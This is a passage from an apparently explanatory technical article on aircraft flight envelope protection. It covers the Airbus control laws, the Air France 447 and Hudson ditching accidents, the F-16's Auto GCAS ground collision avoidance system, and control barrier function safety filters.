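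Rogers' side could cite a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985, rolled over and fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 in two minutes. The crew pulled about 5 g to recover, which tore off large parts of the tail, and landed safely in San Francisco. A hard 2.5 g limit would have prevented that recovery. Lauber replied that an Airbus would have descended to keep its speed long before the upset. Both arguments are about hypothetical flights, and Lauber's assumes that the protections still work when the trouble starts.

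Rogers proposed a button on the sidestick that would add half a g with each of two presses, up to 3.5 g. Lauber answered that an extra half g could turn an incipient stall into a real one, and that there were no data to base training on. The stall objection is easier to answer than the training one. It applies if the button also relaxes the angle-of-attack limit, but designers could release the load-factor limit alone, and then the button would have no effect at low speed.

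An incident in February 2014 supports the case for hard limits. A British military A330 was cruising with passengers on board when the captain moved his seat forward, and a camera caught between the armrest and the sidestick pushed the stick forward. The aircraft dived at up to 15,800 feet per minute. According to the UK Military AAIB's *Service Inquiry into the incident involving Voyager ZZ333 09 Feb 2014* (2015), the crew did not intervene effectively and the envelope protection alone recovered the aircraft. Enough force on the stick overrides a soft limit, and a motorised seat could apply that force without the pilot intending it.

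Airbus reports an 89% fall in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. This is some evidence that envelope protection helps, though those generations also have newer engines, displays and warning systems. The figure cannot show whether hard limits help more than soft ones, because Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the aircraft with such protection.

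### Losing the protections

A limiter needs data on the aircraft's state. When its sensors or computers fail, an Airbus falls back from normal law to *alternate law*, with fewer protections, or to *direct law*, with none. The main differences on the A330 are as follows.

| Law | Stick forwards or backwards | Stick sideways | Load-factor limit | Hard angle-of-attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Roll rate | Yes | Yes |
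| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Roll rate | Yes | No, stall warning only |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Ailerons and spoilers directly | Yes | No, stall warning only |
| Direct | Elevator directly | Ailerons and spoilers directly | No | No, stall warning only |

According to Airbus, normal law keeps working after any single failure, but some combinations of failures remove some or all of the protections. Boeing's 777 can also lose its soft limits. Bartley writes that certain failures, such as the loss of all air data, put the aircraft in a *secondary* mode without envelope protection. The 777's pilots can also select direct mode with a switch, whereas Evans found no single switch in an Airbus that gives the pilot direct control.

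The A330 measures airspeed with three sets of probes, and its computers normally use the middle value. If one value differs too much from the other two, the computers discard it and average the rest. They change to alternate 2 law if the remaining two then disagree, or if the value in use falls by more than 30 knots in one second. This scheme handles one bad probe well but copes badly with a cause that affects several probes at once.

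On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising at night over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigation, the flight control system rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle, and reverted to a control law with fewer protections. The engines and control surfaces still worked. The pilot flying made strong nose-up inputs, and within about 20 seconds the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet per minute and losing speed. It stalled, the crew never recovered it, and all 228 people on board died.

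In normal law, the A330 cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, but in alternate law it can. At cruising altitude and Mach 0.8, the usual angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that sets off the stall warning. The pilots had practised approaches to a stall in the simulator only at low altitude, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response.

Losing the protections also left the pilots with less help than a conventional aircraft would have given them. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who tries to hold height as the speed falls must pull increasingly hard on the controls and can feel the stall coming. The A330 in alternate law still adjusted its own pitch trim to hold the demanded load factor, so with too little thrust it could slow to a stall with the stick centred. Regulators had accepted the lack of this physical cue under special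 conditions because normal law would prevent the stall, but alternate law did not provide that protection.

The stall warning depends on angle-of-attack readings, which the computers treat as invalid when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the vanes that measure the angle need enough airflow. On flight 447, the warning therefore stopped at times while the aircraft was deeply stalled.

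Dropping the angle-of-attack protection was defensible. The stalling angle falls as the Mach number rises, and the computers cannot calculate the Mach number without a reliable airspeed. A fixed limit low enough for high-speed cruise would restrict the pilot badly on approach, and one suited to approach would allow a stall in cruise. Protections that act on false data are also dangerous, as the ATSB's *In-flight upset* shows for another A330. But without the protection, the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable speeds, in an aircraft that had always prevented stalls for them.

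### The last seconds of flight 1549

Five months earlier, an A320 had kept its protections through a worse mechanical failure. On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. About ten seconds later, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine with its own generator, which was a step the crew never reached in their checklist. The NTSB concluded that the aircraft would not have stayed in normal law without it. The captain ditched in the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

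The captain had trouble holding his intended speed, and in the last 200 feet the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that gives a proper margin above the stall. The angle-of-attack protection became active at 150 feet. Below 100 feet the captain pulled the stick back progressively to *flare* (raise the nose to soften the touchdown). The stick reached its rear stop two seconds before impact and stayed there.

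By the stick scale alone, full back stick commands alpha-max, 17.5 degrees, but the aircraft touched down at only 13 to 14 degrees. The NTSB found that the protection had weakened the captain's nose-up inputs. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, quotes the board's performance study on the cause, a software term that opposed the captain's pull on the stick. The term was meant to damp the *phugoid*, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly trades height for speed. The poster objects that a phugoid has no time to develop just before touchdown, which is a fair criticism of using the same damping at every height.

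The protection let the captain pull back as hard as he could without stalling. A stall at that height could have dropped the nose or a wing into the water. But the protection also weakened the flare. The aircraft hit the river descending at 12.5 feet per second (3.8 m/s), on a path 3.4 degrees below the horizontal. The structural analysis for ditching had assumed about half a degree. The impact damaged the rear fuselage, which let in water.

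It is uncertain how much the missing 3.5 degrees mattered. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a page of lessons from the accident, states without qualification that the protection inhibited the flare. The NTSB attributes much of the difficulty to the low airspeed and writes that the aircraft delivered the maximum performance available at the time. That is hard to reconcile with an unused margin, unless "available" means what the software allowed. As a rough upper estimate, 10% more lift throughout the last two seconds would have cut the descent rate by about 2 m/s, or half. The real gain would have been smaller because the nose takes time to rise.

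A higher speed would probably have helped more. In simulator trials of the ditching, pilots who knew what was coming still touched down at descent angles between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees in 11 of 12 usable runs. The exception was an Airbus test pilot who approached fast, levelled off just above the water and let the aircraft slow down.

Airbus's training courses did not mention that the protection could weaken a pilot's nose-up input before the aircraft reached the limit. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require airlines to teach pilots about this effect.

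## Switching to an automatic recovery: ground collision avoidance

Limits on load factor and angle of attack cannot by themselves prevent an aircraft from flying into the ground. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) passes the pilot's commands through unchanged until a crash is almost unavoidable, then flies a recovery maneuver and returns control to the pilot.

### Monitor, backup and switch

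Engineers call this layout of monitor, backup controller and switch the *Simplex architecture*. The switch gives full control to either the primary controller or the backup, so the backup's share of the command, λ, is always 0 or 1.

Hobbs and colleagues set out the procedure for a version that simulates its backup in flight. The filter repeats these steps many times a second:

1. It predicts the state that the aircraft would reach in the next time step under the primary controller's command.
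2. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from that predicted state.
3. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in the backup set, the filter passes on the command.
4. Otherwise, it discards the command and sends the backup's.

When the filter reaches step 4, the backup still works from the aircraft's present state, because the filter looked one step ahead and checked this in the previous cycle, before letting the last command through. A filter that tested only the present state would find the problem only once the backup no longer worked.

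Designers must also decide when the backup gives up control. An *unlatched* filter returns control as soon as the test passes again. In a dive, even a brief pull-up could be enough to pass the test, and an aircraft with an unconscious pilot would then sink back towards the limit and set off the backup again. A *latched* filter keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition holds. Auto GCAS is latched until the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain. It then returns control even if the pilot is still unconscious, so the aircraft might need a second recovery.

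### One activation

Amy Burns, a programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), described the sequence to Air Force Magazine. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of ground heights. In flight, GPS and inertial sensors locate the aircraft on the map. The software scans the terrain ahead, reduces it to a two-dimensional profile of the highest points, and continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began at that moment.

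Let *z*(*s*) be the predicted altitude at distance *s* along the recovery path, *p*(*s*) the height of the terrain profile there, and *b* a safety buffer. The remaining margin is

*m* = min{ *z*(*s*) − *p*(*s*) − *b* } over all *s* on the path.

The recovery starts when *m* falls to zero. This is the same kind of test as *h*<sub>I</sub>, with the ground as the limit. Pilots can choose a normal buffer or a smaller, less protective one for low-level flying.

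Shortly before the trigger, chevrons converge on the pilot's head-up display and a warning sounds. The flight control computers then roll the aircraft to wings level, pull about 5 g until it will clear the terrain, and return control to the pilot.

A conscious pilot can pull harder than the system does. The first pilot it saved, during a steep strafing attack in November 2014, reached 7 g. According to Air Force Magazine, he recovered at 1,680 feet, about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have on its own, although the same article also gives the recovery altitude as just over 500 feet.

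A wings-level pull-up cannot save an aircraft from a mountain too high to climb over. This limitation matters more for slow, heavy aircraft, and Burns suggested that a loaded C-130 transport might do better to turn away. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs for cargo aircraft and small drones with three or more possible manoeuvres. Such a filter can wait until only one of them would still work, so it intervenes later than a filter with a single manoeuvre.

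### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. According to the Air Force, in Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the system must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger. It must also let pilots fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and hold close formation.

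This order makes sense because the software runs throughout every flight and most flights never need it, so even a small chance of harm per flight could outweigh the occasional rescue. Earlier warning systems also got in pilots' way. Burns counted six on the F-16 before Auto GCAS. They often warned too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change.

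Because of this ranking, Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, if the angle of attack is excessive, or if the aircraft is too slow. In those cases the pilot has no automatic protection. The designers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some collisions so that it would not fly a harmful manoeuvre.

The designers set the timing by *time available*, the number of seconds left before a recovery would be too late. If a recovery started at zero, the aircraft would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they felt they could wait no longer. They then rated its timing and their own anxiety. From the results, the designers set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. They count a recovery that begins with less time available as nuisance-free, because an alert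 pilot would already have pulled up. AFRL designed Auto GCAS to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds available.

The aircraft in the earlier example, diving wings-level at 20 degrees and 200 m/s, needs 61 m to level off at 5 g and loses another 68 m for every second of delay. A pilot who started the same 5 g pull with 1.5 seconds to spare would be about 164 m above the ground. Auto GCAS would start well after that, between about 116 m and 78 m. Starting at 78 m leaves only 17 m to spare. If the aircraft managed only 4 g, it would need another 20 m and hit the ground. A 20 m error in the map or the measured altitude could have the same result.

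An earlier trigger would leave more margin for such errors but cause more false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this trade-off with the one in lifts, where designers would rather have the doors reopen needlessly than close on a passenger.

### Arizona, 5 May 2016

The student who passed out over Arizona came from an allied country and was flying with the Arizona Air National Guard. Thuloweit identifies him only by his call sign, Ocho, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. He usually got tunnel vision as the g-load built up, but that day he had no warning. The lowest altitude in the table comes from Airman Magazine, and the others come from Hobbs and colleagues.

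| Approximate altitude | Event |
|---|---|
| Above 17,000 feet | The student loses consciousness in the turn |
| 12,500 feet | His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, radios "two recover" |
| 11,000 feet | The cockpit voice has just called "altitude"; O'Sullivan repeats his call |
| 9,000 feet | O'Sullivan calls a third time; Auto GCAS starts the recovery |
| 8,000 feet | The cockpit voice calls "pull up" |
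| Below 4,400 feet | The aircraft reaches its lowest point |

IFLScience's *Watch As A Jet's Autopilot Kicks In* reports a dive angle of 55 degrees and a top speed of 750 miles per hour. An aircraft diving at that speed and angle loses about 900 feet per second, so only about four seconds passed between O'Sullivan's first call and the start of the recovery.

Ocho woke to the word "recover", was confused for about a second, saw the ground and began to pull back on the stick, but Auto GCAS had already started the recovery. O'Sullivan could not tell from outside whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft until they watched the head-up display recording after the flight.

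The earlier pull-up formula gives a height loss of about 3,800 feet for a 5 g recovery from this dive. The aircraft lost roughly 4,600 feet, and the difference could be height lost while rolling upright. Hobbs and colleagues put the recovery at less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A trigger at 0.25 to 0.8 seconds would leave 225 to 720 feet in such a dive, so if the aircraft's lowest point was close to 3,000 feet, it had much more room than that. Higher terrain nearby may explain this, because the system measures its margin against the highest points in its scan.

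### Counting saves

Before Auto GCAS, flying into the ground was the main cause of death for F-16 pilots. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities and 26% of aircraft losses to it. Air Force Research Laboratory staff attribute about half of F-16 losses to it, so the 26% figure probably covers a wider range of aircraft.

The newest dated official count is in *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, November 2022), which reports 11 F-16s saved since 2014 and three incidents involving F-22s, another American fighter. It also quotes the Air Force Safety Center's aviation chief, who credits the system with saving 15 lives. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. The two counts of lives agree if the Safety Center added the three F-22 pilots to the 12.

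Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli branch still gave those numbers, but said "at least" 13 pilots. Either the system has had no new credited saves in about four years or the company has not updated its figures.

Deciding what counts as a save also takes judgement. The Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* describes them:

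- In December 2016, a disoriented pilot over the Gulf of Mexico heard a warning at 1,540 feet and recovered the aircraft himself. It was descending at 9,400 feet per minute but lost only another 110 feet, less than a second's descent at that rate. He must have reacted almost instantly or already begun to pull up.
- In June 2020, a pilot flying by instruments over Alaska rolled to 135 degrees of bank, nearly upside down, and the nose dropped. The system pulled the aircraft out about 2,600 feet above the ground. This is the save that both organisations accept.
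- In March 2021, a pilot practising a dogfight over the Pacific lost sight of the other aircraft and dived at about 800 miles per hour. The system took over at 4,520 feet, and the aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water.

The first incident is evidence for the warning, not for automatic control. In the third, the pilot was conscious and might have noticed the dive in time.

In 2016, Airman Magazine reported that the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of its F-16s. By late 2022, the count of lives saved had already passed 10. The forecast may have been too low, or the count may include pilots who would have recovered without help.

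A better measure would compare crash rates. If *r* is the earlier rate of ground collisions per flight hour, *H* the number of hours that equipped aircraft have since flown, and *C* the number of ground collisions they have had, then

collisions prevented ≈ *rH* − *C*.

A save count gives none of these three numbers. The formula also holds only if pilots still fly the same kinds of mission. Even a good estimate of prevented collisions would leave out the harm from nuisance activations, which can spoil an attack or pull an aircraft towards another in formation.

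The Air Force had already stopped work on Auto GCAS once because of an accident analysis that left out the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, noticed the omission when he reviewed the analysis in 2003. He obtained the hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. His findings helped to revive the programme.

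AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. There have been too few saves to confirm this. Even if the system had worked in all 11 dives where it was needed, a system with a true success rate of only 76% would do the same about one time in 20.

Flight testing gives a larger sample. According to Airman Magazine, the test team recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. By the same reasoning, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.18%, or one in 560. The dives were planned and the crews were ready for the manoeuvre, so these tests are weaker evidence of how the system would handle the bad data and unusual attitudes of a real emergency.

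Crashes of equipped aircraft would be the most informative evidence, but they are hard to identify from public accounts. Kevin Price, an AFRL specialist and former F-16 pilot, said that the system had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the Air Force's Block 40 and 50 F-16s. On 4 April 2018, however, a pilot of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force display team, died in an F-16 in Nevada. The U.S. Air Force Accident Investigation Board's *Summary of Facts and Statement of Opinion* found that he had lost consciousness in a descending half-loop. He had just experienced negative g, which lowers tolerance to the positive g that follows.

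The Pahrump Valley Times article *Air Force Thunderbirds pilot blacked out before fatal crash in Nevada* reports that the pilot appeared to wake about one second before impact and tried to pull up. At his dive angle, a safe recovery was impossible below 2,300 feet. It is unclear whether his aircraft had Auto GCAS or, if it did, whether the system was active, so the crash may not be a case of the system failing to act. Display flying would be hard for any such system because the planned manoeuvres point the aircraft at the ground from low altitude.

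### Avoiding other aircraft as well

Mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses. AFRL's second system, the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS), tries to prevent them with the same late switch to a backup. Unlike the ground, another aircraft moves, and the two may still collide if both turn the same way. Two aircraft with Auto ACAS therefore exchange data by radio and agree on a pair of manoeuvres. Each aircraft has nine to choose from: pushing the nose down, holding course with the pilot's controls locked out, and seven combinations of roll and pull. This gives 81 possible pairs.

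The designers built the system for training flights, where many of the collisions happen and the fighters can carry the necessary data link. It could do much less to prevent a collision with an aircraft that lacks the link. Air Force Magazine describes one such accident, in which an F-16 hit a civilian Cessna and killed both people in the Cessna.

Ground and air recoveries can conflict. Suppose that pulling up would clear a hillside but hit an aircraft above, that pushing the nose down would clear the aircraft but hit the hill, and that rolling left and then pulling would miss the ground by 40 m and the aircraft by 90 m. A separate air collision avoidance system might select the second maneuver because it does not account for the ground. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS) checks for both threats before selecting a maneuver, so it would rule out the first two and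 select the third.

The alternative is to keep the systems separate and add a module that selects which one controls the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues cite the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, which handles the most critical threat first and then the next, as a human pilot would. Engineers can verify and upgrade each part separately, but they must be especially thorough with the selection module. Handling threats one at a time can also make the aircraft break a limit unnecessarily. If it is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, it may pull up first and cross the boundary, although a climbing turn might have avoided both.

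Integration usually produces a better manoeuvre than ranking, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it costs much more and takes longer. The extra work seems worthwhile for threats as closely linked as the ground and a nearby aircraft. A ranking is more acceptable where one violation is clearly less serious than the other, as crossing an airspace boundary is less serious than hitting a hillside. Designers need a ranking anyway for situations where no manoeuvre avoids every violation.

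Auto ICAS completed a successful flight test programme in 2017, but AFRL later reported that it could not enter service without a data link that was fast, encrypted and practical for everyday use. The link used in the tests did not meet these requirements. AFRL and the United Kingdom planned flight tests on the F-35 for the summer of 2022, and Price expected that aircraft to have the same problem.

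### From the F-16 to other fleets

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its Block 40 and 50 F-16s in September 2014, and more than 600 of them now have it. These aircraft needed only a software update. Older F-16s had analogue flight control computers with no software to modify, so AFRL developed digital processor cards for them. In 2022, about two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s had the system, along with all its active F-22s and nearly all its F-35As.

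The F-22's version also recovers the aircraft automatically but uses a preset minimum altitude instead of scanning the terrain. This is simpler and works well over the sea, but over mountains it protects the aircraft only if the minimum is above the peaks. The F-35 uses terrain data, as the F-16 does. The Air Force planned to introduce Auto GCAS on the F-35 in about 2024 but began in 2019. The F-35 programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's service life.

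The US Navy took longer to pursue Auto GCAS. Defense Daily reported that the manager of the Navy's F/A-18 Super Hornet programme was told to pursue it after a provision in the House's defence bill for fiscal 2019. He thought installing it would be easy but testing it could be expensive, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground".

The Marine Corps acted first, with a related system for its older F/A-18 Hornets called the Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System (ATAWS). NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes the tests. The test squadrons flew 32 flights to check the system's response to different dives, 16 to check for nuisance activations over desert and mountains, and 16 more to test its full performance. They found only minor anomalies and planned to introduce the system from early 2026.

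The older Hornets have manual throttles, so the system can move the control surfaces but cannot reduce thrust. By the pull-up formula, a recovery at 10% lower speed would need about 19% less height. NAVAIR mentions automatic throttle control as a possible improvement for newer aircraft.

The Super Hornet and the EA-18G Growler, its electronic-warfare version, had a terrain warning system, but the pilot had to fly the recovery. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that the Navy requested $18 million for an automatic system in its fiscal 2026 budget and acknowledged that one could have prevented several fatal crashes over the past two decades. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Navy was looking for a supplier of new software for the aircraft's digital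 map and flight control computers. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the Navy would begin installing the automatic system on both types.

The Israeli Air Force's F-16s will also soon receive Auto GCAS, according to an announcement by Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, reported on 2 December 2026 in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The contract is worth tens of millions of dollars.

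## Changing the command as little as possible: control barrier functions

Auto GCAS does not intervene until the last moment, and then it takes full control. A filter based on a *control barrier function* (CBF) acts more gradually by restricting how fast the aircraft may approach a limit. The closer the aircraft gets, the more slowly it must approach. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the method for use in cars. According to Singletary and colleagues, research on CBF filters for fixed-wing aircraft had not gone beyond theory and simulation before the X-62A flights of 2024.

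### The optimisation

Many times a second, the filter solves this problem:

choose *u* to minimise ‖*u* − *d*‖²

subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α*h*(*x*) and *u* in *U*.

- ‖*u* − *d*‖² is the squared difference between the command that goes to the aircraft and the one that the primary controller wanted. It is zero if the command passes unchanged.
- *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) is the rate at which the margin *h* changes if an aircraft in state *x* receives the command *u*.
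- α is a positive number, in units of "per second", that the designer chooses. It has nothing to do with the angle of attack. Engineers call it a gain.
- *U* contains the commands that the aircraft can carry out, such as load factors from −1 to 4 g.

Engineers call this a *quadratic program* because the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the constraints are linear in the command. Computers can solve small ones very quickly.

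When *h* is positive, the condition lets it fall at a rate of at most α*h*. This limit is zero once *h* reaches zero, so *h* may not fall any further. The fastest permitted decrease from a positive value is *h*(*t*) = *h*(0)e<sup>−α*t*</sup>, which approaches zero but never reaches it. The set of states with *h* ≥ 0 is therefore forward invariant.

The argument requires a solution, meaning an available command that meets the condition, to exist at every state in the set. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, call *h* only a candidate until someone has shown this. Any margin can serve as a candidate, but proving that a solution always exists is hard.

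With only one condition and no control limits, the filter does not even need a solver. Let *s* be the amount by which the desired command falls short of the condition, and let *p* list how much *ḣ* rises for a unit increase in each part of the command. If *s* is zero or negative, the command passes. Otherwise

*u* = *d* + *s p*/‖*p*‖²,

which corrects the command in the most effective direction and by just enough.

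Which safe command is nearest to the original depends on how the filter weights changes measured in different units. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-Wing Aircraft With Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2025) weighted the parts of the command so that changing the forward acceleration by 6 m/s² counted as much as changing the roll rate by 0.6 radians per second or the pitch rate by 0.1 radians per second. By choosing the weights, the designer partly decides whether the aircraft escapes by speeding up, rolling or pitching.

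### A floor, if the pilot could command the descent rate

Suppose that the pilot commands the descent rate directly and the aircraft responds at once. Let *h* be the height above the floor and *w* the descent rate. Then *h* falls at the rate *w*, and the condition becomes

*w* ≤ α*h*.

With α at 0.1 per second, the fastest descent allowed is 100 ft/s at 1,000 ft above the floor and 10 ft/s at 100 ft. If a pilot commands a steady 60 ft/s descent, the filter doesn't intervene until 600 ft, then reduces the descent rate in proportion to the height. Ten seconds after reaching 600 ft, the aircraft is at about 221 ft and descending at 22 ft/s. Twenty seconds later, it is at 30 ft and descending at 3 ft/s. Level flight and climbs always meet the condition, so the pilot can climb away from the floor at any time.

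A larger α makes the filter act later and more sharply. At 0.5 per second, it allows a descent rate of 60 ft/s down to 120 ft, but then the rate has to start falling by 30 ft/s per second. That takes an upward acceleration of nearly 1 g, compared with about 0.2 g when α is 0.1.

### From the stick to the altitude

In a real aircraft, the command affects the altitude only in stages. In the wings-level model used earlier for the pull-up, it first changes the load factor, with a short lag. The load factor then gradually changes the pitch angle, which sets the rate of climb or descent. At any instant *ḣ* is the same whatever the pilot commands, so the filter cannot make the condition on *ḣ* hold by changing the command. Engineers say that the altitude has a *relative degree* of three because they must differentiate it three times before the command appears.

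A common remedy is a *high-order* CBF, which turns the descent rule itself into a limit to protect. Define

*h*<sub>e</sub> = *h* + *ḣ*/α.

*h*<sub>e</sub> is nonnegative exactly when *ḣ* ≥ −α*h*. The filter then requires *ḣ*<sub>e</sub> ≥ −α*h*<sub>e</sub>, which involves the vertical acceleration and therefore the load factor. If *h* and *h*<sub>e</sub> both start nonnegative, they stay nonnegative as long as the filter can always find a command that meets this requirement. Accounting for the lag in the load factor requires one more condition, constructed in the same way.

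The table shows two layers applied to the 20-degree, 200 m/s dive from the earlier sections. It assumes that the load factor follows the command immediately, both layers use the same α, and the pilot tries to hold the dive throughout.

| α, per second | Height at which the filter intervenes | Highest load factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,368 m | 1.2 g |
| 0.5 | 274 m | 2.3 g |
| 1 | 137 m | 3.6 g |

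An immediate 3 g pull-up would need 121 m of height. With α at 0.5, the filter intervenes at more than twice that height. With α at 1, it intervenes at about the right height, but partway through the recovery it requires more than 3 g. If the aircraft is limited to 3 g, the optimisation then has no solution.

### When no command satisfies the condition

Engineers call such a problem *infeasible*. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. An object moves along a line with an acceleration between −2 and 2. One of its limits is that position plus velocity plus 1 must not be negative. At position 2 and velocity −2.8, this margin is 0.2, so the object is within the limit. With α at 1, the margin may fall by at most 0.2 per second. It falls at 2.8 minus the acceleration, so the filter needs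 an acceleration of at least 2.6, but the maximum is 2.

When no command within the control limits meets the safety condition, the flight computer still has to send one. It can send the strongest command available or relax the safety condition until a solution exists. Molnar and colleagues point out that both methods lose the formal guarantee. Chen and colleagues know of no general method that guarantees a solution under control limits without a control invariant set. Designers who don't use such a set rely on tuning, which may work in every test and still fail in an untested case.

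For linear models, Mousavi and colleagues derive tests that find infeasible states before the system runs. In the example, they halved the first-layer gain for two of the object's other limits, which left the limits unchanged but excluded some fast approaches to them. They then used their test to show that a final gain of at least 7/19, or about 0.37, gives a solution at every remaining state. The tests also identify conflicts that no final gain can remove, so a designer knows to change the limits or the earlier layers instead of tuning that gain further.

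They also simulated an aircraft with limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load factor, using only the ailerons and rudder to enforce them. A comparison filter that enforced only the roll-rate and sideslip limits let the sideways load reach 0.00975 g, above the limit of 0.008 g. Their filter kept all three quantities within their limits, with a peak sideways load of 0.0077 g, and needed only two clamping operations and some fixed arithmetic at each step. Their proof covers only the linear model, so the evidence for the nonlinear aircraft comes from the simulation.

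### Another aircraft and a boundary at the same time

Molnar and colleagues used a model with seven variables: three for position, three for orientation and one for speed. The filter could change the forward acceleration, the roll rate and the pitch rate. In the model, the aircraft always points exactly where it is going and must bank to turn.

In their main scenario, the aircraft flies east at 161 m/s. Another aircraft approaches from the right, on course to collide with it after 25 seconds, and two vertical boundary planes lie ahead. The margins are the distance to the other aircraft minus 30 m and the distance to each boundary minus 15 m. The minimum of these three margins has kinks, but a CBF needs a margin with a well-defined slope, so they used a smooth approximation of the minimum. With their settings, the approximation can understate the smallest margin by up to 157 m, which makes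 the filter more cautious than necessary but never less safe.

They compared three ways of building the filter.

The **high-order CBF** filter made the aircraft speed up and climb out of the way when the only hazard was the other aircraft. When the only hazard was a boundary, it commanded the aircraft to slow down and stop in mid-air. The filter never uses roll rate, because roll rate turns the aircraft only by first changing its bank angle. It therefore acts one stage later than acceleration and pitch rate and does not appear in the filter's safety condition. That left braking as the only way to avoid the boundary, and the model counts stopping in mid-air as safe because it does not include stall.

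**Backstepping** first works out a safe turn rate, then subtracts a penalty from the margin when the actual turn rate differs from the safe one, so the roll rate affects the margin directly. In the combined scenario, the aircraft accelerated, climbed and turned left to avoid the other aircraft, then turned right to stay inside the boundaries.

The **model-free filter** computes only a safe velocity, which the existing autopilot then tracks. The proof requires the autopilot's tracking error to shrink faster than the filter lets the aircraft close on the limit. This filter also handled the combined scenario, by slowing and turning the aircraft, but it needed larger control inputs than backstepping did.

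A practical advantage of the model-free version is that it leaves the low-level flight controls unchanged. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) argues that conventional CBF filters are hard to fit into certified flight control systems, where any change to how the aircraft responds is costly and difficult to validate.

The backstepping filter never stopped intervening after it had turned the aircraft away from the boundary. The aircraft flew alongside the boundary instead of returning to its route, because the route crossed the boundary. A filter that makes the smallest change at each instant does not plan a way to the destination. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses this kind of side effect, in which a filter can make a system that would otherwise reach its target get stuck somewhere else,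 repeat a cycle or drift away indefinitely.

Molnar and colleagues then tried the backstepping filter on a more detailed model of the VISTA, which the model's developers had fitted to flight-test data. A neural network issued the commands, and the filter kept the aircraft clear of a second aircraft. The simulation would stop if the aircraft exceeded limits on angle of attack, load factor, control surface movement and several other quantities. The proof does not cover these limits, and the run finished only because Molnar and colleagues had tuned the filter's settings to avoid exceeding them.

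The study is good evidence that a filter designed on a simple model can steer a realistic one, but much weaker evidence that the filter would work in an arbitrary encounter. The simulations with the detailed model covered only the collision scenario, without a boundary. In the simpler simulations, the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed, and the filter had that aircraft's exact position and velocity. A real filter would have to estimate both from sensors, and the other pilot might turn. Molnar and colleagues left control limits and hardware experiments to future work, and suggested handling the limits with backup manoeuvres.

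### A solution that always exists

A *backup CBF* combines the optimisation with the simulated escape described earlier. The filter simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and applies the CBF condition to points along the simulated path. At each point, the command may not reduce the predicted margin by more than α times that margin per second. A similar condition keeps the end of the path inside the backup set.

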